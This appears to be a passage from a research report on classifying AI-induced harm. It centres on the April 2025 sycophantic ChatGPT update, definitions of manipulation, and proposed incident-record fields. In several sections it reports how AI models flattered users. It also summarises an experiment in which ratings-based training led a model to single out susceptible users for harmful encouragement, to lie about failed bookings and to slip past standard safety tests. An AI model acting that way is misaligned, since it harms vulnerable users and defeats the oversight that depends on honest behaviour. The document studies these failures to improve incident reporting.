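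AI-induced incidents include both misuse and malfunction. Misuse covers using AI to commit crimes, such as building a bioweapon. Malfunction includes hallucinations, reward hacking and "sycophancy, encouraging user delusions or self-harm". The last example is the best match for the April update in any of these security schemes, because it includes both the behaviour and the harm to the user, and doesn't require an attacker.

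The workshop also treated misuse and malfunction as a full category, with a session and breakout groups on the subject. Raunak and Cihon plan separate recommendations on how to respond to such incidents, while updates to existing cybersecurity guidance would cover attacks on AI. This division would let security teams keep their definitions while accidents are handled separately.

But the two working definitions set different thresholds. Raunak and Cihon count an attack as an incident if it "actually or imminently" endangers an AI system, so a company could report one that it stopped in time. An AI-induced incident must have caused harm, and OpenAI's accounts of the April update identify no injured person. The update might therefore not qualify, even though its behaviour almost exactly matches the example. Adding "or imminently" to the second definition would help, but somebody would still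 need evidence that a user was close to being harmed.

"Malfunction" is also a debatable word for a model that did what its training rewarded. Hoffmann's scheme for CSET separates systems that fail from those that work as intended but do damage. The word matters less here because Raunak and Cihon's definition also covers harm from an AI system's development and use. Grouping misuse with malfunction may cause more trouble in practice. A company can ban the account of someone who is trying to build a weapon, but it has to change its product if the product's flattery leads people into delusions.

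All this is still a proposal. The workshop's web page, which NIST last updated on 27 May 2026, describes the results as input for future guidelines. Raunak and Cihon suggest focusing the new recommendations on harm to national security and public safety. A chatbot that encouraged someone to attack a neighbour would probably qualify, and one that encouraged suicide might, but one whose user gradually stopped trusting their own judgement probably would not.

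## Whether manipulation needs a manipulator

NIST's workshop proposal classes sycophancy as a malfunction. Other people would call it manipulation, and the choice of word affects what investigators look for. If manipulation requires a person who intends it, the April 2025 ChatGPT update was not manipulation, and a taxonomy needs another name for what happened to users. If intent is not required, one label can cover both a fraudster and a badly trained assistant.

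Philosophers, AI researchers and lawmakers have proposed at least four ways to decide whether manipulation needs a manipulator. Two imaginary cases, along with the April update, help to compare them. In the first, a companion app (a chatbot that plays a friend or partner) begs users to stay whenever they say goodbye. In the second, a doctor tells a smoker with poor circulation that he will probably lose his foot if he keeps smoking. The doctor wants to change the patient's behaviour and may well frighten him, but few people would call that manipulation, so a good definition should exclude it.

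### Intent and concealment

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulating someone as "intentionally and covertly influencing their decision-making" by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Under this definition, the manipulator must intend to influence the person, the person must be unaware of the influence and unable to discover it easily, and the influence must work through a weakness such as a bias or an insecurity.

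Concealment matters most in their argument. Many things influence people, but they can allow for the influences they notice. A shopper who knows that a salesman earns commission can give less weight to his praise for the expensive model. People can't do this when the influence is hidden, whereas persuasion and even coercion are usually open.

Guilt trips are a problem for this view. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the philosopher Robert Noggle notes that people commonly count guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure as manipulation, although the target can hardly miss them. Susser and colleagues suspect that a person who guilt-trips openly has usually tried to hide the tactic and failed. The philosopher Radim Belohrad requires only that the manipulator's intention be hidden.

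Noggle also gives an example of why intent seems so important. Passengers on a crowded train inevitably bump into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door as it closes to make him late for a job interview. Intent makes the man blameworthy. But the rival would be just as late if the bump had been an accident, which is a reason to include both deliberate and accidental bumps in a record of harm.

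Some philosophers think people can manipulate others without planning to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) cites Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. This might describe a manager who wants more daily users and never asks how the product attracts them. Whether it describes OpenAI depends on how seriously managers took the testers' doubts, which outsiders can't easily establish.

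AI researchers often still treat a hidden aim as part of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface for exposing chatbots' tactics, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. ChatGPT's users may not have known how their ratings affected its training, but nobody had given the model an objective to steer them towards.

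### Indifference to reasons

Klenk argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation can be done openly and that its distinctive feature is carelessness. *Digital Well-Being and Online Manipulation*, an earlier statement of the view, describes a manipulative action as an attempt at "directed but careless influence".

"Directed" influence is not accidental, but nobody has to intend it. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a Cardiff University blog post that sets out this part of the view, includes influence from recommender systems and generative AI, because what a system optimises for can explain its influence.

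"Careless" describes how the influencer chooses a method. Someone who shares fake news to show loyalty to a group picks stories that signal membership, whether or not they give readers good reasons to believe anything. Klenk later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "carelessness" suggested laziness and many manipulators take great care.

This view suits trained systems because researchers can study what a system optimises for without knowing anyone's intentions. But it may be too broad, since it could count a friend as manipulative for comforting a mourner by saying that nothing could have been done, with little thought for whether that is true. It is also hard to apply to a system with several aims. OpenAI's reward signals covered correctness as well as users' approval, so ChatGPT was not wholly indifferent to reasons. Klenk's definition gives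 no measure of how much indifference is enough.

### Incentives in training

Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. Researchers can check for this incentive by tracing a path from the system's action, through a change in the person, to the reward. For the April update, the path would run from a flattering reply to a pleased user to a thumbs-up.

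An incentive alone does not establish manipulation. A system may never learn to act on it, perhaps because it had too little training. Some incentives are also harmless. A program that chooses maths exercises to improve pupils' results has an incentive to change what they believe about maths, and it could not help them without doing so.

Manipulation also does not require an incentive, since a language model can copy manipulative behaviour from the novels in its training data. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat incentives as one of four dimensions of manipulation, alongside intent, covertness and harm, and do not settle on a single definition.

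A system's intent can be defined as behaving as if it were planning how its actions will affect some objective. This definition excludes accidental effects without assuming that the system has a mind, but researchers have no agreed way to measure intent in this sense. Covertness is also difficult to assess, because a user may know that they are talking to an AI but not how the company trained it. To establish harm, researchers must estimate how the person would have changed without the system.

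The incentive is still worth recording, because developers can change it. Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn.

### Effects and European law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. Its ban on manipulation has four main conditions:

1. The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
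2. The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also applies to an objective or an effect and requires significant harm, but it does not require a purposefully manipulative technique.

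The words "or the effect" mean that a company need not have wanted to distort anyone's behaviour, but "purposefully" seems to require more than an effect. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discusses a draft of the law, interprets the word as requiring intent, but says an AI system could meet that requirement by behaving as if it were planning. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines also accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques its provider never intended, for example because those techniques earn better human feedback in training. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban.

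The harm condition is a bigger obstacle for slow cognitive harm. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, notes that the Act covers harm that accumulates, but doubts that it will prevent a chatbot from worsening someone's mental health over months of seemingly insignificant conversations. Telling users they are talking to an AI is unlikely to solve this, since people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know what it is.

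### Where the accounts disagree

| Account | April update | Pleading companion app | Doctor's warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional, hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No: nobody planned the flattery | Yes, if the developer designed the pleas and users don't see through them | No: the doctor is open about the aim |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Probably: approval helps to explain the flattery | Yes, if the app pleads because pleading keeps people talking | No: the doctor is pointing to a real risk |
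| Incentives and three other dimensions (Carroll and colleagues) | Clear incentive; intent, covertness and harm uncertain | Clear incentive if training rewarded long chats | Perhaps an incentive, but no concealment |
| Effect (Article 5) | Doubtful: no identified decision or injury | Only if significant harm is likely | No: the warning helps the patient decide, and the Act covers only AI |

The accounts disagree most about the companion app. Suppose a product manager at one company wrote the pleas, while at another company they emerged because training rewarded long conversations. A lonely user of either app reads the same sentence and stays for the same extra hour. Susser and colleagues' definition would separate the two cases, which helps in deciding whom to blame but is much less useful for recording what happened to the user.

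A patient is reportedly more likely to choose an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% fatality rate, although the figures mean the same thing. A surgeon has to put one of them first. On Klenk's view, the surgeon manipulates the patient if they choose whichever figure will get the patient to agree, but not if they aim to make the risk clear.

Klenk's account is the most useful of the four for a taxonomy. It covers influence that nobody planned, excludes the frank doctor, and directs investigators to training records that a company can produce. Labeling a record "unintended manipulation" would make clear that nobody is being accused of planning it. The label should not imply an injury either. As *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues, a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so a claim of lost autonomy needs separate evidence.

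### Manipulation that nobody asked for

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on users' ratings can by itself produce manipulation. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth. These two groups stood in for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

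The researchers used four settings, and the model learned a different harmful behaviour in each:

- In therapy-style chats, it encouraged users who wanted support for drug use, theft or violence. It praised a pharmacist's plan to sell the pharmacy's medicine to pay for gambling, and advised her on keeping the stock count right.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
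- When users were unsure about trying something risky, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, it agreed strongly with users' views, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. At first, every simulated user rewarded them, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which as few as 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement and the rest preferred good advice. The model learned to give the 2% harmful encouragement and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. It identified the 2% from background notes about each user, even when the notes did not describe them as gullible.

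Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish this model from the original, so a developer who looked only at average scores could release it without noticing anything wrong. Williams and colleagues compare the behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model and that a particular cue triggers. In this case the cue was a susceptible user, and no attacker had planted the response.

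The remedies tested worked poorly. Safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, and they improved the model's test scores, which could give false reassurance. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and more often discouraged people from making them, which is harder to detect.

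The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to deceive people for their own benefit. This resembles intent, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces an answer.

The experiment shows that targeted manipulation can emerge from ratings alone, but not how often it does in real products. It used no real people, and some settings were contrived, such as a booking tool that always failed. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma-2, gave similar results. The assumption that a few people reward harmful replies is plausible, since the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged had above-average ratings. There is no evidence that ChatGPT singled out vulnerable users in April 2025, though average test scores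 would not have ruled it out.

### Process harm and outcome harm

A manipulative reply may fail to change anyone's mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, therefore separates process harm from outcome harm. Process harm lies in how someone is influenced, because manipulation undermines their ability to reason and decide. Outcome harm occurs if their beliefs or behaviour then change in a way that is bad for them.

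The study had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement and gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics with half of these people. For the other half, they gave it the goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

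Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. These opinions and actions were the proxies for outcome harm. To assess process harm, another language model checked the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency.

Gemini used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. In the policy experiments, the people who talked to these two versions did not differ significantly on any outcome, although both versions were generally more persuasive than the cards. If cues were a good guide to influence, the people who talked to the version told to manipulate should have changed their views or behaviour much more than the others.

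Elsewhere, instructions to manipulate led more people to become surer of an existing view about investments and more to switch sides about supplements. But a hidden goal did not guarantee influence, since Gemini without those instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's views about supplements.

Individual cues were no more consistent. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These correlations don't show that the cues caused the changes. Gemini may, for instance, have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct the correlations for the number of comparisons.

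Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap in 1,035 people's conversations with GPT-4o. They applied nine measures from earlier research on manipulation and persuasion. Eight had no significant correlation with how much people's beliefs changed, and the ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but their predictions still often had large errors.

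Cues are therefore poor evidence of outcomes. Good arguments also change beliefs, so a changed belief is weak evidence of manipulation. The 8.8% figure can't be applied to ordinary assistants because Gemini had a covert goal in both groups. None of the eight cues was flattery, so many of ChatGPT's flattering replies in April 2025 could have passed a check for those cues.

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate, but their check for manipulative cues doesn't depend on anyone's purpose, so researchers can already measure a manipulative process without first identifying a manipulator.

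### Naming a substitute adversary

An analyst who must complete an "adversary" field for the April update has three candidates: the developer, the model and the user.

The developer is the most plausible manipulator, but to name the developer as one, the analyst would have to invent a hostile intention, as with an ATT&CK entry. Investigators might then look for a secret plan and clear the company when they find none. Carroll and colleagues hold designers responsible for the safety of their systems whether or not they intended the manipulation, so an analyst can assign responsibility without inventing a motive.

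Naming the model as the adversary fits Williams and colleagues' experiment better than it fits April. Their chatbot identified susceptible users and treated them differently, as a con artist would. But it did so because of the ratings, so a developer who deleted it and trained another model on the same ratings could expect the same result. Naming the model would also leave out the people who chose those ratings and could change them.

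Users who gave a thumbs-up because they liked a compliment were not attacking the chatbot, although some users do try to corrupt one deliberately, as Tay's did. Williams and colleagues add that people might even accidentally train a model to behave harmfully towards users who share their profile. Recording these people as the adversary would blame them for harm done to them, and could lead a company to restrict its users when it needs to change how it uses their ratings.

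## What a taxonomy would need to record

The first three schemes in the table list hostile actions. The other seven can record harm without an attacker, but each leaves out something important about the April 2025 ChatGPT update.

| Scheme | Must someone have a goal? | What an entry records | Where the cause can lie | Harms it can name | What follows from an entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | Yes, an attacker | An action that serves an attacker's goal | The attacker | Loss of systems, data or money | Ways to block or detect the action |
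| ATLAS | Yes, an attacker or tester | An attack on an AI system | The attacker | Harm to users, but not psychological harm by name | Defences against attacks, with few or none for user harm |
| DISARM | Yes, an operator, perhaps unidentified | A step in a campaign | The operator | None | Countermeasures against the campaign |
| AI Incident Database | No | A specific event | An AI system that helped to cause harm | Psychological harm and damage to knowledge, among others | A public record to learn from |
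| MIT codes | No | A risk or incident | A human or an AI, before or after release | Overreliance, loss of agency and false information, among others | Nothing specified |
| CSET codes | No | A harm event or issue | One of six mechanisms | Tangible and intangible harm | Advice that depends on the mechanism |
| OECD form | No | An event or series of events | Options such as "contributing factor" | Psychological harm, among others | A field for actions taken |
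| NIST risk guide | No | A possible event | Attack, accident, equipment failure or disaster | Harm that comes through information or systems | A risk level |
| VERIS | No | A security incident | Seven kinds of action, including error | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | Comparison with other incidents |
| NIST's 2026 proposal for AI-induced incidents | No | An event that caused harm | An AI system's development, use or malfunction | Delusions and self-harm, among others | Separate guidance, still to come |

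A taxonomy that filled these gaps would need eight things:

1. An optional actor. The analyst names an attacker if there is one and otherwise writes "none known".
2. Four separate fields for the cause: the training incentive, the product's design, the dynamics of the conversation and the user's circumstances. MIT's choice between "human" and "AI" can't distinguish them.
3. Separate fields for process and outcome. DISARM covers only what the operators did, while the AI Incident Database needs harm or near harm.
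4. Exposure over time, meaning how many people used the product, how much and for how long.
5. A comparison with what would probably have happened otherwise.
6. Severity, duration and reversibility. "Psychological harm" can mean a bad evening or a permanent illness.
7. Confidence, stated for each claim. The evidence that ChatGPT flattered people is much better than the evidence about why.
8. A response owner, meaning the people who can change the cause.

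### Finding a cause when nothing broke

An accident can happen even when every part of a system works as designed. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of car ferries in Washington state that once came to a standstill because rental cars on board would not start. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that shut a car down if it moved with the engine off, and the ferries' movement triggered it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI systems.

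The handbook teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a way to look for such problems in advance. It has four steps:

1. List the losses that matter to the people involved, and the hazards. A hazard here is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions.
2. Draw the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller (a person, organisation or program) acts on something and gets feedback about the result.
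3. Look for control actions that could create a hazard.
4. Work out why a controller might take them.

For an assistant trained on users' approval, the losses could include a user's health and their ability to judge for themselves. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three AI systems: a sepsis warning for premature babies, an insulin pump and an image generator. Safety engineers usually consider deaths and damage, but the researchers had to add losses such as those of autonomy and creativity.

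The hazard is that the product reinforces a user's false belief or harmful plan. This won't always lead to a loss. Praise for the soggy cereal cafe, for example, probably hurt nobody. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant that releases radioactive material. Whether anyone dies depends partly on the wind and how close the nearest city is, but the engineers can control only the release. Similarly, OpenAI can't control which of its users are prone to delusions, but it can control how much its model flatters them. A taxonomy should therefore record the user's circumstances as a condition, without implying blame.

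OpenAI's managers are at the top of the control diagram because they approve or block releases. Below them, the training team sets the reward signals that shape the model, and the model replies to users. Ratings, test scores and testers' comments go back up as feedback. Control runs both ways between the user and the model, because the user's messages also steer the replies. Rismani and colleagues found that an AI component can be controlled in one setting and act as a controller in another, so analysts should not give it a fixed role.

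*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes the main ways a control action can be unsafe. The April update provides an example of each.

| How the action is unsafe | April update |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | Managers did not block the release when testers had doubts |
| Someone takes it and creates a hazard | The training team added a reward signal that probably favoured flattery |
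| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | OpenAI released the model before measuring sycophancy |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The rollback stopped at the March version, which was also sycophantic |

Poor feedback was one reason for these actions. Managers could tell from thumbs ratings and return visits whether users were pleased, but not whether they had come to believe something false. Leveson and Thomas describe a university's flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking. The nose of a real aircraft dips slightly as it stops, but the simulator didn't reproduce this, so pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Adding the missing movement was a better solution than buying stronger pedals or blaming the pilots, and the equivalent for OpenAI was to add a sycophancy test.

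The diagram also helps to identify the response owner. The training team can change a reward signal, and managers can change a decision to launch. Rismani and colleagues also found that retraining, updates or wider use can outpace the safeguards a company designed for an earlier version, a cause that traditional STPA seldom considers. A record should therefore name the model version.

STPA shows how harm could happen, but not whether it did or how often. The handbook recommends a related method, CAST, for accidents that have already happened. CAST uses the same model of how accidents occur. STPA also takes a lot of expert work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that its main users are safety-critical industries such as aviation, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes the effort it takes, rather than its value, as the main constraint. A company could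 reduce this effort by analysing each product once and referring to that analysis in later records.

### Behaviour, impact and the user's circumstances

A control diagram shows little of what users experience. Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *From Lived Experience to Insight*, surveyed 283 people with experience of mental health conditions who said an AI assistant had affected them badly. From 290 usable accounts, the researchers drew up separate lists of 19 AI behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 kinds of user context. The behaviours include excessive agreement or flattery, and the impacts include reinforced false beliefs, over-reliance and loss of agency.

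The lists need to be separate because the same behaviour can affect people differently. The researchers illustrate this with short stories that combine several survey responses. In one, an assistant advises John, who is restless but coping, to express his anger directly, and he loses trust in the assistant. In another, an assistant tells Leah, who is struggling with her body image, to "regain discipline", and she suffers physical harm. Both replies count as harmful suggestions, so a record of the behaviour alone would not show that the harms differed.

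About 34% of the accounts described effects lasting a few days, 28% a few weeks, and 8% up to a year or more. The survey included only people who reported a bad experience, so these figures can't be applied to users generally. Because the effects varied so much in length, a taxonomy needs a separate field for duration.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates process from outcome more strictly. Its taxonomy lists 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as letting a chatbot decide whether one's feelings are justified, and separately lists 35 harms, including loneliness and loss of autonomy. The researchers applied both lists to 114 chat histories from 110 adults who used the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one of the behaviours in 63.2% of the histories but a harm in only 10.5%, so treating the behaviours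 as harm would have made harm look about six times as common.

The coders counted an outcome as a harm only if the interaction with the AI caused or worsened it. If a user was already miserable about something else and told the chatbot, the coders treated the misery as background. Any taxonomy of cognitive harm should adopt this rule.

Dependence still appears in both lists, so some of the association the researchers found between overreliance and harm may come from how they defined the two. Some of the behaviours are also mild. For example, a user who asked a chatbot about its life as a spy was coded as treating it as a genuine companion. A new taxonomy should define dependence once and count it as an outcome only when it harms the person.

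HARM66+, the taxonomy by Khan and Prithula, lists 66 kinds of intended and unintended harm. It has codes for mental health harm, exploitation of psychological vulnerability, and loss of individual control, agency and choice. A simple false belief is harder to place. The closest code for individuals is "Cognitive Manipulation and Behavioral Control", and choosing it means attributing the belief to manipulation before anyone has investigated the cause.

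The more useful part of HARM66+ is its treatment of duration and reversibility, which Khan and Prithula consider essential to judging how serious a harm is. They also list features that make harm hard to notice, including long delays, feedback loops, and small harms repeated across a large population. But they assess reversibility for whole categories, and call psychological and cognitive harm partially reversible. That may be true on average, but a delusion can end in death. On their duration scale, "medium-term" begins at one year, so most of the effects in the survey by Chandra and colleagues would count as short-term. An analyst should rate the individual case and give its duration in days or months.

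### Surveillance with incomplete reports

Public health agencies have long had to work with incomplete reports. A rise in reported cases may mean that a disease is spreading, that doctors are testing more people, or that news coverage has made doctors more attentive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. The number of reported incidents depends on how often a system causes harm, how much people use it and how likely they are to report a problem.

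The researchers propose six phases for a type of incident:

1. No known cases.
2. Rare cases.
3. Rapid growth without effective controls.
4. A persistently high level without effective controls.
5. A persistent but lower level with effective controls.
6. Rare cases with effective controls.

Each phase suggests a different response, from early-warning monitoring to audits and mandatory reporting.

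To test the idea, they studied self-driving cars, because California requires companies to report every collision and the number of miles driven. They compared these reports with the AI Incident Database. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12, and the phases assigned from them matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The researchers concluded that experts must interpret incident data using what they know about the technology and its deployment. Chatbot companies have no such duty to report conversations and injuries, so experts on chatbots would have less data to interpret.

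In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) nevertheless try to estimate the number of conversations in which Americans seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them. They combine figures on chatbot use with OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning and its tests of how well different models respond.

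| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a reply | 60% | 33% |

By this estimate, the number of bad replies rose by about two thirds even though each conversation became safer. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures from October 2025 to other companies and to the previous year. The researchers' statistical model gives only 58.6% weight to the conclusion that use rose while harm per conversation fell. They also counted replies, which are part of the process, rather than injuries.

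The same study shows how a single entry can distort a total. An automated search of the AI Incident Database found two matching harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's population estimates and one about chatbot personas on several platforms. A taxonomy should therefore use separate record types for events and population estimates, and no total should combine them.

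A taxonomy would also need to record dates. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that year-to-year comparisons can't detect a rise that reverses within the year. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, so an annual figure could miss even a large effect.

### From a weekly percentage to attributable harm

OpenAI's estimate for possible psychosis or mania, 0.07% of 800 million weekly users, comes to 560,000 people. To find out how many cases ChatGPT might account for, an analyst has to subtract the number expected without it:

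$$\text{excess cases} = N(p-b)$$

Here $N$ is the number of users, $p$ is the share who show the signs, and $b$ is the share of similar people who would show them anyway. Nobody has measured $b$. If it were 0.06%, then 480,000 of the 560,000 people would have shown the signs without ChatGPT, leaving 80,000 who would not have.

Changing the assumed baseline by one person in 10,000 changes the result by 80,000 cases. At 0.05% the excess doubles to 160,000, and at 0.07% it disappears. At 0.08% there would be 80,000 fewer cases than expected, perhaps because ChatGPT had helped some people or because those who were very ill used it less. Even a reliable excess would not prove that ChatGPT was the cause, because people who choose to use it may differ from those who don't.

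Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 doesn't reliably give a yearly total either. The total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people show signs every week, to about 29 million, if they are different people each week.

Nobody becomes emotionally attached to ChatGPT without using it, so the baseline is zero and nothing needs to be subtracted from OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million people. It is still uncertain whether the attachment hurts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on AI and mental health as limited, with small samples and no long-term studies.

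For the April update, the right comparison is with the March version of GPT-4o. Suppose the update had raised the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.070% to 0.072%. Among 500 million weekly users, that would be 10,000 more people in a week. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, OpenAI would have needed an A/B test with about 28 million people in each group. A small test could easily miss the increase, and a large enough one would expose 28 million people to a suspect model. Testing the model's replies before release is cheaper and safer.

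### Two sample records

The table applies the eight requirements to the April update and to P1, a participant in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. P1 treated a companion chatbot called Alaric as a romantic partner.

| Field | April update | P1 and Alaric |
|---|---|---|
| Type and dates | Release of a product; 24 to 29 April 2025, with some sycophancy before and after | One person's case; dates not published |
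| Actor | None hostile; OpenAI's staff wanted a more intuitive personality | None known |
| Cause: training incentive | New signal from users' ratings; weaker influence of the main reward signal | Unknown |
| Cause: product design | Default model for everyone, with better use of memory | A companion that plays a romantic partner |
| Cause: conversation dynamics | Model endorsed what users already thought | P1 confided in Alaric and it responded with care and affection |
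| Cause: user's circumstances | Varied and mostly unknown | Health problems and difficult experiences |
| Process | Flattery, validation of doubts, encouragement of anger and impulsive acts | Emotional support that may have reinforced reliance |
| Harmful outcome | No identified injury | Guilt about neglecting Alaric, and sadness when it seemed less interested |
| Beneficial outcome | Users preferred the answers; no measured benefit to their wellbeing | P1 said Alaric had helped to keep her alive; it also encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse |
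| Exposure | About 500 million weekly users for up to five days | Frequent conversations; total time not published |
| Comparison | March version of GPT-4o; difference in harm not measured | Life without Alaric, or with a less affectionate chatbot; unknown |
| Severity, duration and reversibility | Unknown for users; OpenAI replaced the model in about a day | Repeated distress; duration and reversibility unknown |
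| Confidence | High for the flattery, moderate for its causes, low for any injury | High for what P1 wrote, low for what caused her feelings |
| Response owner | Those at OpenAI who set reward signals and approve releases | Those at the companion's developer who control its behaviour |

The April record has no victim, but it preserves much more information than the label "issue" would in the AI Incident Database. Its most serious gaps are the comparison and the outcome, so those are the next things to investigate.

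P1's record needs separate fields for benefit and harm because one doesn't cancel out the other. If Alaric helped keep her alive, that matters far more than some guilt. But the developer could still try to keep the support and remove whatever made her feel guilty for being away. A single net score would hide that possibility. For a whole population, Mengesha and colleagues are right that analysts should consider net harm, because a chatbot may also prevent some harm.

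### Persuasion, disagreement and privacy

A taxonomy that doesn't require a manipulator could still avoid including every advertisement, sermon and piece of advice from a friend if analysts applied two conditions. An individual case would need a person who is worse off and evidence linking this to the product. A hazard would need evidence, such as an experiment, that the product's behaviour can harm people. A doctor who frankly warns a smoker about losing a foot meets neither condition, and neither does an assistant that changes someone's mind with good evidence, as long as the person isn't worse off.

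The conditions leave some hard cases. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery made people more certain that they were right in a quarrel. This harm may be too small to record for one person, but it could matter across millions of users. An analyst could record it as a population-level hazard and leave the individual outcome blank. A friend's flattery may have the same effect, but a company can correct its product for everyone at once.

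Coders would disagree about some entries. Nguyen and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa. The median was 0.76 across the 36 codes for which they could calculate it, and only two codes fell below 0.60. This is encouraging for such a subjective task, but the coders were five of the study's authors who had practised together, so outside coders might do worse. Thirteen of the harms never appeared in the final data, so nobody knows how reliably people can code them.

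Coders will probably agree least about causes, because a transcript doesn't show how a company trained its model. They should be able to write "unknown", and the database should show where they disagreed. Better agreement would not correct for missing cases. Abraham and colleagues found that news-based incidents matched California's collision reports poorly, and this would still be true even if every coder agreed.

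Privacy is the most serious of the three objections, because the conversations that matter most are often about suicide, illness or sex. Nguyen and colleagues used only donated chats, ran their AI tools on local computers and paraphrased every quotation. Even so, only 167 of the 303 people in the original survey agreed to share their data. Those who refused may have had worse experiences or more private ones, and either would bias the results.

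Most of the proposed fields don't require a transcript. Companies could supply the training incentive, the number of users and the test results without revealing anything an individual wrote. They could also run classifiers on their own systems and publish only totals. Open models performed satisfactorily on 12 of the 14 behaviours studied by Nguyen and colleagues, but one message in five in the test sets was a positive example. In the actual chats, users let the chatbot judge their feelings in only about one message in 150, so a classifier would raise many more false alarms for each real case.

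Outsiders also can't easily check the totals a company publishes. Inspectors could examine a small sample on the company's premises, which would intrude on far fewer people than a public archive. Few companies currently have to report anything like this. Mengesha and colleagues note that California's law covers only a handful of developers, and only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. The EU requires reports of some serious incidents, but no authority has to combine or publish them.

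### Extending a threat framework or linking to it

MITRE could add these fields to ATLAS. Security teams already use MITRE's catalogues, so they would have one place to look and one set of names. But most of the new fields would be empty for a typical attack, as would the tactics field for a typical accident, and anyone counting attacks would have to filter out the accidents.

A separate hazard taxonomy with links to ATLAS would work better. Suppose an attacker plants false memories in a chatbot to feed a user's delusion. The ATLAS record would describe the attacker's steps, and a linked hazard record would describe what happened to the user. The April update would need only a hazard record. If an attacker later exploited the same model's tendency to flatter, an analyst could create an ATLAS record and link it to the existing hazard record.

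The shared parts also fit more naturally on the safety side. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA can be used for security as well as safety, so an attack can be one of several causes of a hazard.

Linking would also let organisations keep most of their existing formats. McGregor counts about 23 organisations in incident reporting, 16 in threat intelligence and 19 industry centres for sharing security information, and lists common data fields among the possible tasks for NIST. These organisations could agree on a few fields, such as the product, version, dates and outcome, without all adopting one taxonomy.

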